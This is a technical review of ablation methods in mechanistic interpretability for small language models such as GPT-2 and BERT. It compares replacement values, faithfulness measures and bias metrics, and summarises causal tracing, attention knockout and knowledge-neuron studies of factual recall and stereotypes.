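# Locating factual and bias circuits in small language models by ablation, and how far the results can be trusted

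## Facts, biases and components in a small transformer

Ablation is a method for finding which parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour. An experimenter switches a part off, runs the network again and measures how the output changes. In language models, researchers use it to look for the parts involved in recalling facts (completing "The capital of France is" with "Paris") and in producing social biases (completing "The nurse said that" with "she"). This work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a trained network's behaviour by its internal computations. Much of it uses GPT-2 small, the smallest of a family of models that OpenAI released in 2019, with about 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

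### One prompt through GPT-2 small

Given the prompt "The capital of France is", the model splits the text into five tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a learned vector of 768 numbers, called an embedding, for each token and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The sum is the starting state of the residual stream, a vector at each token position that every later part of the model reads from and adds to.

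The stream then passes through 12 layers, each with an attention part, made up of 12 heads, and an MLP part. At each position, a head computes a query vector and compares it with the key vectors at that position and all earlier ones. The better a key matches, the more the value vector at its position counts in a weighted sum. The head maps this sum from 64 numbers back to 768 and adds the result to the stream. Code usually joins the 12 heads' sums and multiplies them by one large matrix. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) shows that this is the same as each head independently adding its own vector to the stream, so it makes sense to speak of removing one head.

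Heads are also the only components that move information between positions. The model computes its prediction from the last position, which is the position of "is", so information from the word "France" has to get there through at least one head.

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block works on each position separately. It expands the 768 numbers to 3,072 hidden units, called neurons, passes each through a nonlinear function, and projects the result back to 768. Each neuron therefore adds one fixed direction to the stream, scaled by the neuron's activation. The definition of a neuron varies between papers. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (D'Souza, 2026) also uses the word for each of the 64 numbers in a head's output.

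If $x_i$ is the stream entering layer $i$, $h_{i,j}$ the layer's $j$-th head and $m_i$ its MLP block, one layer computes

$$x_i' = x_i + \sum_{j=1}^{12} h_{i,j}(x_i), \qquad x_{i+1} = x_i' + m_i(x_i').$$

Heads and MLP blocks first rescale their input, a step called layer normalisation, which the formula includes in $h$ and $m$. After the last layer, the model normalises the final vector once more, and the unembedding matrix turns it into a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities.

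Constant terms aside, the final vector at the token "is" equals the sum of 157 pieces: the embedding, 144 head outputs and 12 MLP outputs. Each piece depends on the earlier ones, so deleting one removes its direct contribution to "Paris" and usually changes the pieces that come after it.

### Components, ablation and circuits

A component is any part of the model on which an experimenter can intervene.

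| Component | Number in GPT-2 small | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | 12 | the outputs of 12 heads and one MLP block |
| Attention head | 144 | one vector per token position, built from this and earlier positions |
| MLP block | 12 | one vector per token position, built from that position alone |
| MLP neuron | 36,864 | one fixed direction, scaled by a single number |
| Edge | 32,491 | one component's output as it enters one input of a later component |

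Because the residual stream is a sum, every component receives the output of every earlier one, and each of these connections is an edge. In the table, a head's query, key and value count as three separate inputs, the embedding counts as a sender, and the final logits count as a receiver. Finer units also exist, such as the features that a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network, extracts from an activation.

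Ablating a component means replacing its activation (its output on a given prompt) with a value that should carry no information about that prompt, then running the rest of the model. The replacement can be zero, an average over many prompts, or the value from a different prompt. Ablating a head changes the input of everything downstream. Ablating an edge replaces the sender's contribution to only one receiver's input, and all other receivers still get the original. A head may do one thing at "France" and another at "is", so *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) treats each pair of a head and a token position as a separate node.

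A circuit is a subset of components and edges that researchers claim carries out a given behaviour. Wang and colleagues test such a claim by ablating everything outside the circuit $C$ and comparing what remains with the full model $M$. If $F$ is the average score on the task, their measure of faithfulness is the gap $|F(M) - F(C)|$. The share $F(C)/F(M)$ is often easier to read. For example, a circuit that scores 3.2 where the full model scores 4.0 is 80% faithful, which is the threshold Veloso and Schütze (2026) require in *GKnow*. The share can exceed 100% because some components make the right answer less likely, and a circuit that leaves them out can score higher than the full model.

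A circuit can also be highly faithful without being the whole mechanism. If a model contains two identical circuits in parallel, and either is enough to produce the answer, each is perfectly faithful on its own but leaves out the other. Wang and colleagues therefore add a completeness test, which requires the circuit and the full model to still behave alike after an experimenter removes the same components from both.

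A component is necessary for a behaviour if ablating it damages that behaviour, and the ablation is specific if it leaves other behaviours alone. Necessity is easy to show without specificity, because ablating enough of the model will destroy any fact in it. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) test for specificity by changing a stored fact and then checking the model's accuracy on an unrelated one. The same check works for an ablation.

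The table also shows one practical reason for studying small models. Testing each edge of GPT-2 small separately on 1,000 prompts takes over 32 million runs, and the number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of heads. There is also a scientific reason. Wang and colleagues compare their model to the model organisms of biology, which are worth studying in detail because some of the findings are likely to apply to other organisms. How much carries over from GPT-2 small to the leading models, which are orders of magnitude larger, has to be tested. From here on, "small" means up to about 3 billion parameters, and larger models are listed with their size.

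### Measuring a fact

Meng and colleagues represent a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (France, has as its capital, Paris). The prompt supplies the subject and relation, and the probability of the object as the next token measures how well the model recalls the fact.

Many studies prefer the logit difference, the logit of the right answer minus that of a chosen wrong one. Softmax divides the exponentials of all logits by the same total, so the total cancels:

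$$\text{logit}(\text{Paris}) - \text{logit}(\text{Rome}) = \ln\frac{p(\text{Paris})}{p(\text{Rome})}.$$

A logit difference of 2 makes "Paris" about 7.4 times as probable as "Rome". In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) trust this measure most because components add to the residual stream and, apart from the final normalisation, the logits are a linear function of it. A head that adds 2 to the difference does so whatever the other components contribute. Measured in probabilities, the same head can look negligible or decisive, depending on the baseline. Multiplying the odds of "Paris" by 7.4 raises its probability from 0.2% to 1.5%, or from 27% to 73%.

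The choice of wrong answer determines what the measure can detect. A component that raises every city name equally does not affect the measure if the wrong answer is "Rome", but it would count as part of the fact if the wrong answer were "banana". The difference can shrink because "Paris" fell or because "Rome" rose, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two answers separately. They also warn against relying on accuracy while searching for components, because most components make only partial contributions, and accuracy does not change unless the top answer does.

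### Measuring a bias

The procedure for pronouns is nearly the same. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) divide the probability of the anti-stereotypical continuation by that of the stereotypical one. In their example, the model assigns "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4% after "The nurse said that". The ratio is about 0.14, whereas a model with no preference would have a ratio of 1. The natural logarithm of that ratio, about −2, is the logit difference between "he" and "she". The two scales behave differently when researchers average over prompts, because a few extreme ratios can dominate the average.

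Other studies measure a sentiment gap by giving the model the same prompt about different groups and comparing how positive the continuations are. This method misses flattering stereotypes, such as "Asians are good at math".

Ablation studies often use StereoSet, a broader test (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2020). It contains 16,995 crowdworker-written items about 321 target terms in four domains (gender, profession, race and religion). Each item offers a stereotypical, an anti-stereotypical and an unrelated option. For "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", the options are "soft", "determined" and "fish". Half of the items have a blank to fill, like this one, and the other half offer whole follow-up sentences. To score GPT-2 on the fill-in items, Nadeem and colleagues insert each option and compare the average log probability per token of the full sentences.

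Two percentages come out of this. The language modelling score, *lms*, is the share of comparisons in which the model prefers a meaningful option to the unrelated one (ideally 100). The stereotype score, *ss*, is the share in which it prefers the stereotype to the anti-stereotype (ideally 50). The combined score, iCAT, is

$$\text{icat} = \text{lms} \times \frac{\min(\text{ss},\, 100 - \text{ss})}{50}.$$

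The iCAT score is 100 for an ideal model, 0 for one that always takes the same side, and 50 for one that chooses at random. For the term "mother", Nadeem and colleagues gave one model an *lms* of 97.2 and an *ss* of 77.8, so its iCAT is 97.2 × (100 − 77.8)/50, or 43.2.

Under this formula, an ablation can raise a model's iCAT by damaging it, because damage pushes the model towards random choice, which has a perfect *ss*. For example, a model with an *lms* of 90 and an *ss* of 62 has an iCAT of 68.4. If an ablation makes the model worse at English, so that *lms* drops to 80 and *ss* to 55, iCAT rises to 72. *Ss* also counts only wins, so it does not change when an ablation narrows a preference without reversing it.

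The items are also open to doubt. The scoring treats any preference as bias, even one for "delicious" over "disgusting" in "The chef made ___ food", an example Nadeem and colleagues raise themselves. Their crowdworkers all lived in the United States. The label "SS" can also refer to a rescaled score. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026), a paper on models stored at lower numerical precision, converts the original percentage to a scale where 1 is best and 0 is worst, so the 77.8 for "mother" becomes 0.444.

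### Factual and stereotyped gender

A typical model continues both "The sister is nice, isn't" and "The nurse is nice, isn't" with "she". The first prediction is correct because being female is part of what "sister" means, while the second relies on a stereotype about who becomes a nurse. Veloso and Schütze call these factual and stereotypical gender, and their benchmark GKnow contains matched prompts for both. They count personal names such as Mary as factual gender, which they concede is open to question. For pronouns, they track the probability of the expected word, its opposite and the neutral "they", so they can see whether probability lost by "she" after "nurse" moves to "he", to "they" or to neither.

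Distinguishing biases from facts matters because the same component may raise the probability of "she" in sentences about both nurses and sisters. An experimenter who ablates it and tests only on nurses will report less bias and miss that the model also assigns "she" a lower probability for sisters.

Some measures of bias mix factual and biased associations. Vig and colleagues define a "total effect" by replacing "nurse" with "man", which raises the he/she ratio from 0.14 to 13.1, and taking 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. A model with no stereotype about nurses would have a ratio of 1 for "nurse" but would still score 12.1, because it links "man" with "he". An ablation can therefore lower the total effect by weakening either that link or the one between "nurse" and "she".

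### Present, used, needed

Reports that a fact or bias "is in" some head or neuron can mean quite different things.

Researchers usually show that a model's activations contain some information by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts, say, whether a sentence is stereotypical from the activations it causes. But Vig and colleagues point out that activations may contain information by coincidence, without the model ever using it. D'Souza tests for presence and use separately. He ranks heads by how much they contribute to a probe's accuracy, then sets the top-ranked units to zero in the running model to see whether its preferences shift.

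A stronger claim is that the model uses the component, meaning that in an ordinary run the information flows through it into the answer. Another claim, stronger in a different way, is that removing the component changes the model's behaviour. Neither of these two claims implies the other. If two heads both pass on "Paris" and either is enough to produce the answer, the model uses both, but ablating only one changes little. Conversely, Heimersheim and Nanda note that while a model processes "The Colosseum is in", its activations also encode that the text is English and that it states a location. Ablating a component that carries only the language could lower the probability of "Rome" even though that component never contained any knowledge of the Colosseum.

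## What is put in place of the removed activation

When an experimenter ablates such a component, how far the probability of "Rome" falls also depends on the value that replaces the component's output. A transformer has no way to mark a component as absent, so later layers compute with the replacement value even if it is zero.

### Six replacements

Let $A(x)$ be a component's activation on the prompt $x$, and let $M_A(x, a)$ be the model's output on $x$ when the experimenter sets that activation to $a$. The methods differ in the value they use for $a$.

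| Method | Replacement $a$ | Question | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | $0$ | What happens if the component contributes nothing? | Later layers may never have met a zero there |
| Mean ablation | $\mathbb{E}[A(X)]$, the average over a reference set of prompts | What depends on how the component varies between prompts? | Whatever the reference prompts share survives |
| Resample ablation | $A(X')$, where $X'$ is a random other prompt | What happens if the component carries another prompt's information? | The new value can mislead the rest of the model |
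| Counterfactual replacement | $A(\pi(x))$, where $\pi(x)$ is a matched prompt with one thing changed | Does the component carry what differs between the two prompts? | Whatever the two prompts share stays hidden |
| Optimal ablation | $\arg\min_a \mathbb{E}[L(M_A(X,a), M(X))]$ | How well could the model do without information from the component? | The tuned constant may bring unused mechanisms into play |
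| Gaussian noising | $A(x) + Z$, where $Z$ is random noise | What breaks when the activation becomes unreadable? | Some information survives, and the noise creates activations the model never meets |

In the optimal ablation row, $L$ measures how far the ablated model's output is from the original output $M(X)$.

Papers use these terms differently. Heimersheim and Nanda use "resample ablation" for replacing an activation with one from a matched prompt, as does *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a paper on the consistency and specificity of circuits. Below, "resample" means that the replacement comes from a random prompt, and "counterfactual" means that it comes from a matched one.

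*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* uses zero ablation in its main experiments but acknowledges that zero is arbitrary, because there is no reason to expect it to be a component's neutral state. The component's average activation is a more plausible neutral value, but it is still imperfect. If a neuron is inactive on most prompts and strongly active on a few, its average is a weak activation that it may almost never have.

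The average also depends on the reference set. If every reference prompt asks for a capital, the average activation still carries the information that the answer is a city, and mean ablation will miss a component that supplies only that information. Information can also remain when researchers average separately at each token position, because the longest prompt may be the only one with a token at the last position. The average there is then that prompt's own activation.

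Gaussian noising usually acts on the input embeddings. Meng and colleagues add noise to the embeddings of the subject tokens, with a standard deviation three times that of ordinary embeddings. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the method is very sensitive to the noise level.

### How the sign can change

Suppose a component has an activation of 1.5 on this prompt and 2.0 on average, and it adds its activation directly to the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome". Zero ablation lowers the difference by 1.5, so the component seems to support "Paris". Mean ablation replaces 1.5 with 2.0 and raises the difference by 0.5, so the component seems to work against "Paris".

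*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a paper on attention heads in reasoning models, splits an activation into two parts that explain the disagreement:

$$A(x) = \mu + \delta(x), \qquad 1.5 = 2.0 + (-0.5).$$

Here $\mu$ is the average and $\delta(x)$ is this prompt's deviation from it. Zero ablation removes both parts and changes the logit difference by $-(\mu + \delta(x))$. Mean ablation removes only the deviation and changes it by $-\delta(x)$. The two changes have opposite signs whenever the activation lies between zero and its average. In the example, the component pushes towards "Paris", but less than usual.

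Whether a head's mean output or its deviation from that mean matters depends on the behaviour being studied. A head that adds 2.0 to the "Paris" logit on every prompt carries no information about France, so mean ablation is right to ignore it. But a head that adds 2.0 to the logit of "he" relative to "she" after every profession may be relevant to a study of bias, and mean ablation finds no effect because the head's deviation is zero.

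Averaging over prompts adds another complication. In this simple additive case, the changes from mean ablation cancel out over the reference set, because the deviations sum to zero. Squaring the changes before averaging prevents this. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the activation, the average squared change is

$$\text{zero: } \mu^2 + \sigma^2, \qquad \text{mean: } \sigma^2, \qquad \text{resample: } 2\sigma^2.$$

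Resampling scores twice as high as mean ablation, although both remove the same information. The extra $\sigma^2$ comes entirely from variation in the replacement value.

The gap between zero and mean ablation depends on how far the average activations are from zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares the accuracy lost under each method when the 1% of units most involved in a grammatical construction are ablated. In the Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, the two sets of losses correlate at 0.988 or higher. Average activations in these models are around 0.0001 or less, so both methods insert nearly the same value. The correlation is 0.766 in Gemma and only 0.541 in GPT-2, where averages are often well away from zero. Of these models, the choice of method therefore matters most in GPT-2, which is used in much of the work on small models.

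The same experiment shows why ablations need a random control. Mean ablation of the selected units reduced accuracy by 7.88% on average, but mean ablation of random units reduced it by 5.82%.

In a hobbyist's experiment on Google's Gemma-2-2B, a finding disappeared when the method changed. The experimenter trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 12 and picked out a feature that responds to repeated text, as when a sequence runs "A B … A" and "B" should come next. To find the attention head that drives this feature, the experimenter then ablated the layer's heads one at a time and recorded the change in the feature's activation.

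| Head in layer 12 | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 2 | about 0% | +14% |
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |

Zero ablation singles out head 3, but under mean ablation none of these heads lowers the feature, and the largest change is an increase when head 2 is ablated. However, ablating head 6 lowered a second feature, which responds to parallel phrasing, by about 30% under both methods.

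The experimenter's explanation is that zero ablation pushes the network into a state that never occurred in training. A simpler explanation, also consistent with the arithmetic above, is that head 3 raises the feature by a roughly constant amount, which mean ablation preserves. The experiment does not distinguish between the two. It tests copying in one layer of one model, with no resampling condition, so it is evidence about the method but not about facts or biases.

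### Noise or a matched prompt

The best-known early comparison, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023), covers two ways to corrupt a prompt. Zhang and Nanda either added Gaussian noise to the key tokens or swapped them for similar ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" for "The Colosseum". They then ran models on the corrupted prompt, copied in one activation from the clean run and measured how far this restored the right answer.

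The factual recall experiment used 145 pairs of prompts and GPT-2 XL, which has about 1.5 billion parameters. It restored five neighbouring MLP blocks at a time at the last token of the subject. When the subject was corrupted with noise, recovery peaked clearly around layer 16, in line with the earlier claim by Meng and colleagues that MLP blocks in the early to middle layers recall facts. When the subject was swapped for another, the peak almost disappeared. Across different numbers of restored blocks, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped subjects.

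With noise, the peak effect of restoring several blocks together was also 40% to 75% larger than the sum of the effects of restoring them singly. Zhang and Nanda suggest that a window of restored blocks may keep out corrupted information that would otherwise flow between them.

To find out why noise behaves differently, they used indirect object identification (IOI), a task in which the model should continue "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues had already described the circuit for this task in GPT-2 small. The circuit includes name mover heads, which copy the name they attend to.

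On clean prompts, the name movers place 0.58 of their attention on the right name. Swapping a name keeps this pattern but reverses the roles of the two names. Noise splits the attention, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the heads that steer the name movers brings back the whole logit difference after a swap, but only about half of it after noise. Noise therefore seems to remove information and also damage the parts of the model that would use it once restored. Noise even made one head in the first layer look harmful, although Wang and colleagues had found that it helps.

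Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping tokens wherever a matched prompt exists, but they do not dismiss results obtained with noise. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, swapping tokens gave a sharper peak than adding noise.

Another reason to prefer the logit difference to probability is that probability can miss heads that work against the original name. After a swap, that name has a probability of only about 0.03, so such a head can lower it by about 0.03 at most. Measuring by probability missed one of the two known harmful heads in the IOI circuit.

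### The best possible constant

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can reduce a model's performance. It can remove information about the prompt (deletion), or it can add false information (spoofing), which either makes the model process the prompt as if it were a different one or conflicts with the remaining activations.

An ablation can delete a component's information or replace it with false information, and the two can produce very different losses. Suppose a classifier has two possible inputs with different correct answers and relies on a single component to tell them apart. If an ablation only deletes information, the classifier should give each answer a probability of 50%, for a loss of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. If the experimenter instead inserts the component's activation from the other input, the classifier gives the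 wrong answer a probability of 100%, and the loss is infinite.

Optimal ablation is meant to isolate the effect of deletion. It replaces the activation with the same constant on every prompt, chosen to keep the ablated model's predictions as close as possible to the full model's. Li and Janson measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. They initially set the constant to the average activation, then adjust it by gradient descent.

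No replacement that is independent of the prompt can have a lower expected loss than the optimal constant. Resampling in effect picks a constant at random each time, so its expected loss is an average over many constants, and the optimal constant's loss cannot be higher than that average. Zero and the mean are also constants, and any loss they cause beyond that of the optimal constant must come from spoofing, because the optimal constant carries no more information about the prompt than they do.

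Li and Janson tested each head and MLP block of GPT-2 small on IOI.

| Measure | Zero | Mean | Resample | Counterfactual | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss from ablating one component | 0.0584 | 0.0405 | 0.0559 | 0.0296 | 0.0035 |
| Optimal-ablation loss as a share of this method's loss (median component) | 11.1% | 33.0% | 17.7% | 88.9% | 100% |
| Rank correlation with counterfactual replacement | 0.590 | 0.825 | 0.828 | 1 | 0.907 |

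By this reasoning, spoofing accounts for two thirds of the effect that mean ablation measures on the median component, and almost nine tenths of the effect that zero ablation measures. Counterfactual replacement comes much closer to the optimum on the median component, but its average loss is still more than eight times the optimum's. For a few components, then, a matched prompt's activation must increase the loss far more than a well-chosen constant does.

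Optimal ablation also makes small circuits look better. With 1,000 of the model's 32,491 edges left intact, the best circuits have 32% lower loss under optimal ablation than under counterfactual replacement, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resampling.

Tuned constants might produce a behaviour from parts that the model does not normally use for it, as Li and Janson acknowledge. To check this, they tuned constants for random circuits of 400 to 500 edges, whose average loss on IOI was 2.72, against 0.18 for a selected circuit. The gap suggests that constants alone cannot produce the behaviour, but it does not show that the full model uses the same route as the selected circuit.

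To study factual recall, Meng and colleagues used causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject and then restores one activation at a time. Li and Janson instead replaced the embeddings of the subject's tokens with a trained constant. On held-out prompts, GPT-2 XL gave the right answer an average probability of 30.6%. Noise reduced this to 12.3% and the constant to 8.7%, so the constant hid the subject more thoroughly. Li and Janson then measured what share of the lost probability each restored component recovered.

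Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6% with the constant, while no window of five attention layers recovered more than 20.2% with noise. For windows centred on layers 15 to 23, the average recovery fell from 7.0% with noise to 1.7% with the constant. The effects of single layers also became visible with the constant, and layers 30, 32 and 34 each recovered more than 8% on their own.

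The peaks are higher partly because Li and Janson train the constant to maximize recovery from the restored component. The drop in the middle layers is harder to explain this way and suggests that noise had spread small effects over layers that contribute little.

Their results also weaken the claim that the last token of the subject is a special site for recall. With noise, restoring five MLP blocks at that token alone recovered 19.3%, more than half of the 33.8% recovered by restoring them at all of the subject's tokens. With the constant, restoring them at the last token recovered 11.1%, less than a third of the 35.2% recovered at all of the tokens. The earlier tokens of a name may therefore matter more than they appeared to in the noise experiments.

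### What a matched prompt can reveal

In counterfactual replacement, the two prompts share almost all their tokens, so the inserted activation fits with the rest of the run, and any change in the answer must come from the one difference between the prompts. The method also suits the way people ask about facts and biases. For example, to find where a model distinguishes France from Italy, it makes sense to exchange only the country.

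Patching in an activation from another prompt measures only the contrast between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda compare "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these finds components that distinguish Merkel from Biden. It misses components that represent that the sentence is about a political leader or that the answer should be a country, although the model needs these to produce "Germany".

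Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, measured how strongly the partner prompt affects the result for factual recall in GPT-2 small. They replaced a component's output at the last token with its output on a partner prompt and computed

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[(Y - Y_{\text{swap}})^2]}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)},$$

where $Y$ is the logit difference before the swap and $Y_{\text{swap}}$ the logit difference after it. For the first MLP block, the score was 0.214 when the partner had a different subject and a different relation. It stayed at 0.172 when the two prompts shared a subject, but fell to 0.081 when they shared a relation. Attention in layer 9 showed the opposite pattern, falling from 0.067 to 0.014 when the prompts shared a subject.

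Changing only the subject, as most studies of facts do, will therefore underestimate the contribution of the first MLP block at this position, while changing only the relation will miss most of the contribution of attention in layer 9.

Guo and colleagues also compared swapping with zero ablation. For the first MLP block, the swap score was 2.3 times the zero score, so inserting the wrong content did more damage than removing the content. In one example, GPT-2 small correctly completes "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" with "Yahoo". When they inserted the block's output from "Cologne Carnival can be found in", "Yahoo" dropped from first to 95th place. By the formulas for the additive case, a swap should score higher than zero ablation when an activation varies between prompts by more than its average size. This reasonably describes a component that carries content, but it also means that part of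 the swap score is spoofing.

In bias experiments, the association detected depends on the partner prompt, which supplies the replacement activation. Replacing "nurse" with "man" mixes the stereotype with the meaning of "man", as in Vig and colleagues' total effect. Replacing "nurse" with another profession avoids this but measures the difference between two stereotypes.

The choice of which token to replace also affects which heads are found. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second mention of "John" with "Mary" in the IOI prompts, they detected only one of the three name mover heads. When they changed the first mentions of both names instead, almost every variant of the method found all three.

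Many behaviours have no suitable partner prompt. Li and Janson give the example of "Paris is a city in the country of" and "Paris is not a city in the country of". The extra "not" shifts every later token by one place, so an activation copied by position comes from the wrong word. Li and Janson also class counterfactual replacement as a partial ablation, because the inserted activation still depends on the original prompt and may carry information that helps the model answer.

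### Which results survive a change of method

Large effects from ablating a well-chosen group of components tend to persist when the replacement value changes, though the evidence comes mostly from other tasks and larger models. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that zero ablation of the five heads most important for school mathematics in Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score on the GSM8K test by 40.6 points, while mean ablation lowered it by 36.3. Both lowered general performance by 1 point. Removing five random heads lowered the GSM8K score by about 6 points. The similar results for zero and mean ablation are consistent with the finding that average activations in Llama models are close to zero, and GPT-2 may not behave the same way.

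The choice of replacement can change the measured size of an effect without changing which tasks are mainly affected. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) ablated the neurons most important for one task in Qwen2.5-32B (32 billion parameters) and measured accuracy on other tasks. For formal reasoning, counterfactual replacement lowered accuracy by 32.9 points on related tasks and 2.7 on unrelated ones. Mean ablation lowered it by 8.0 and 0.6, and zero ablation by 6.2 and 0.7. All three methods show that the neurons mainly serve related tasks, but estimates of how much those tasks depend on them differ by a factor of about five. Han and colleagues attribute the larger drops to counterfactual values being "actively misleading".

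The choice of replacement affects scores much more when a circuit is kept in isolation than when it is removed. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) tested the same set of components both ways. When the experiment removed the set, results under zero, mean and resample ablation agreed to within seven percentage points. When it kept only the set and replaced everything else, the model's prediction stayed the same in 33% of cases under zero ablation, 5% under mean ablation and 3% under resample ablation.

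Zero ablation gives the highest faithfulness score here because it also deletes components outside the circuit that make the answer less likely. A faithfulness score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what replaced the rest of the network's activations.

Rankings of single components are also sensitive to the replacement value, but a better experimental design can help. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tests how well different rankings find the backup heads in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, which take over when other heads fail. A random ranking scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone scores 0.603 with zero ablation, 0.691 with resampling, 0.699 with Gaussian values and 0.753 with mean ablation. A ranking that accounts for other ablated heads scores between 0.941 and 0.974 under all four replacements. For this task at least, ablating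 heads one at a time hurt the ranking more than any choice of replacement value did.

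## Removing components that carry facts

Between 2021 and 2024, researchers developed four main ways of locating the components that carry a fact. They restored activations in a damaged run, blocked attention between words, set single neurons to zero, or deleted edges until only a circuit remained. These experiments mostly used BERT and GPT-2 models. Since 2025, researchers have moved to newer models and found partly different results.

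### Causal tracing

Causal tracing runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should continue with "Seattle".

1. In the clean run, the experimenter stores every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", and the model usually loses the answer.
3. In the restoration run, the experimenter adds the noise again but resets the residual stream to its clean value at one token and one layer. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

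If $P$, $P_*$ and $P_{*,h}$ are the probabilities of "Seattle" in the three runs, then

$$\text{total effect} = P - P_*, \qquad \text{indirect effect of } h = P_{*,h} - P_*.$$

Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts known to GPT-2 XL. The probability of the right answer averaged 27.0% in the clean run and 8.47% in the corrupted run. Restoring the stream after layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 percentage points, almost half of the loss. The paper's appendix gives a smaller figure for what seems to be the same measurement, a rise to 15.0%, or about 6.5 points. When they took the best layer for each fact, the average rose to 19.5%, which suggests that the most effective layer differs between facts.

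The residual stream contains everything that earlier components have added, so this result does not identify a specific component. Meng and colleagues therefore also restored the outputs of MLP and attention blocks separately. Restoring a single block had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last token of the subject, restoring ten MLP blocks recovered up to 6.6 percentage points of the answer's probability, and restoring ten attention blocks recovered up to 1.6. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt, where restoring the best group of ten attention blocks raised the answer's probability to 16.5%.

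These experiments restore parts of a corrupted run rather than removing components from an intact one. In the test closest to an ablation, Meng and colleagues restored the stream at one layer but froze that token's MLP outputs at their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers then had no effect, while restoring higher layers worked nearly as well as it had without the freezing. Freezing the attention outputs produced no such pattern. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers retrieve properties of the subject, and that attention in later layers copies those properties to the end of the prompt.

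GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large, each with fewer than 800 million parameters, gave similar results, though the effects peaked at different layers. Individual facts can depart from the pattern. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token is "Windows", not "Player". Zhang and Nanda's comparison showed that the middle-layer peak also depends on using noise.

### Blocking attention

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) examines how information about the subject reaches the answer. It uses attention knockout, which stops one position from attending to another by setting a head's attention score for that pair to $-\infty$ before the softmax, so the weight becomes zero. Because the head's weights must still sum to one, the knockout also increases the weights on the remaining positions.

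Geva and colleagues tested GPT-2 XL and GPT-J (6 billion parameters) on about 1,200 prompts each, such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the answer is "Apple". They chose only prompts that the model completed correctly. In a window of nine layers in GPT-2 XL, or five in GPT-J, they stopped the last position from reading the subject. The probability of the answer fell by up to 60% when the window lay in the middle to upper layers. Blocking the other words, which express the relation, reduced the probability by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. The last position therefore seems to receive the relation first and the subject later.

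These falls are relative, so a 60% fall lowers a probability from 50% to 20%. They may also understate how much the model depends on the route. Geva and colleagues note that information can cross between two positions in layers below the blocked window, so they block several layers at once.

To find out what the subject's last token encodes by then, they multiplied the residual stream at that token by the unembedding matrix and took the 50 highest-scoring words. For "Iron Man", these included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "armor". They then measured the attributes rate, which is the share of these 50 words that appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject, leaving out common words. It rose through the layers to nearly 50%.

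Geva and colleagues next zero-ablated MLP or attention outputs at that token across ten consecutive layers of GPT-2 XL. Removing early MLP outputs lowered the attributes rate at layer 40 by about 88%, while removing attention outputs lowered it by less than 30%. This supports the view that MLP blocks build up information about the subject, and it places that process in earlier layers than causal tracing did. However, zeroing ten blocks is a drastic intervention, and the attributes rate describes an intermediate vector rather than the model's answer, so the 88% drop does not mean that the model lost 88% of its facts.

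The main disagreement with Meng and colleagues is about attention. For 68.2% of prompts, the attention output at the last position had the final answer as its top word in at least one layer, compared with 31.3% for MLP outputs. The answer had ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so the heads had to select it from many other associations. In 30.2% of these cases in GPT-2 XL, the weights of at least one head, taken alone, linked a subject token to the answer. Attention heads therefore seem to store some associations themselves, as well as moving information that MLP blocks have recalled.

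### Knowledge neurons

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021), Dai, Dong and colleagues had earlier tried to locate facts in single neurons. They used BERT-base, a 12-layer model that fills in a missing word using the text on both sides of it. Their data covered 27,738 facts, with an average of about nine phrasings per relation. A typical prompt is "The capital of Ireland is ___".

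Let $P(w)$ be the probability of the right answer when the experimenter sets a neuron's activation to $w$, and let $\bar w$ be its original activation. Dai and colleagues gave each neuron the attribution score

$$\text{Attr} = \bar w \int_0^1 P'(\alpha \bar w)\, d\alpha = P(\bar w) - P(0).$$

The first expression is their definition, which they approximated in 20 steps. The second follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, so the score is the effect of zero-ablating that neuron.

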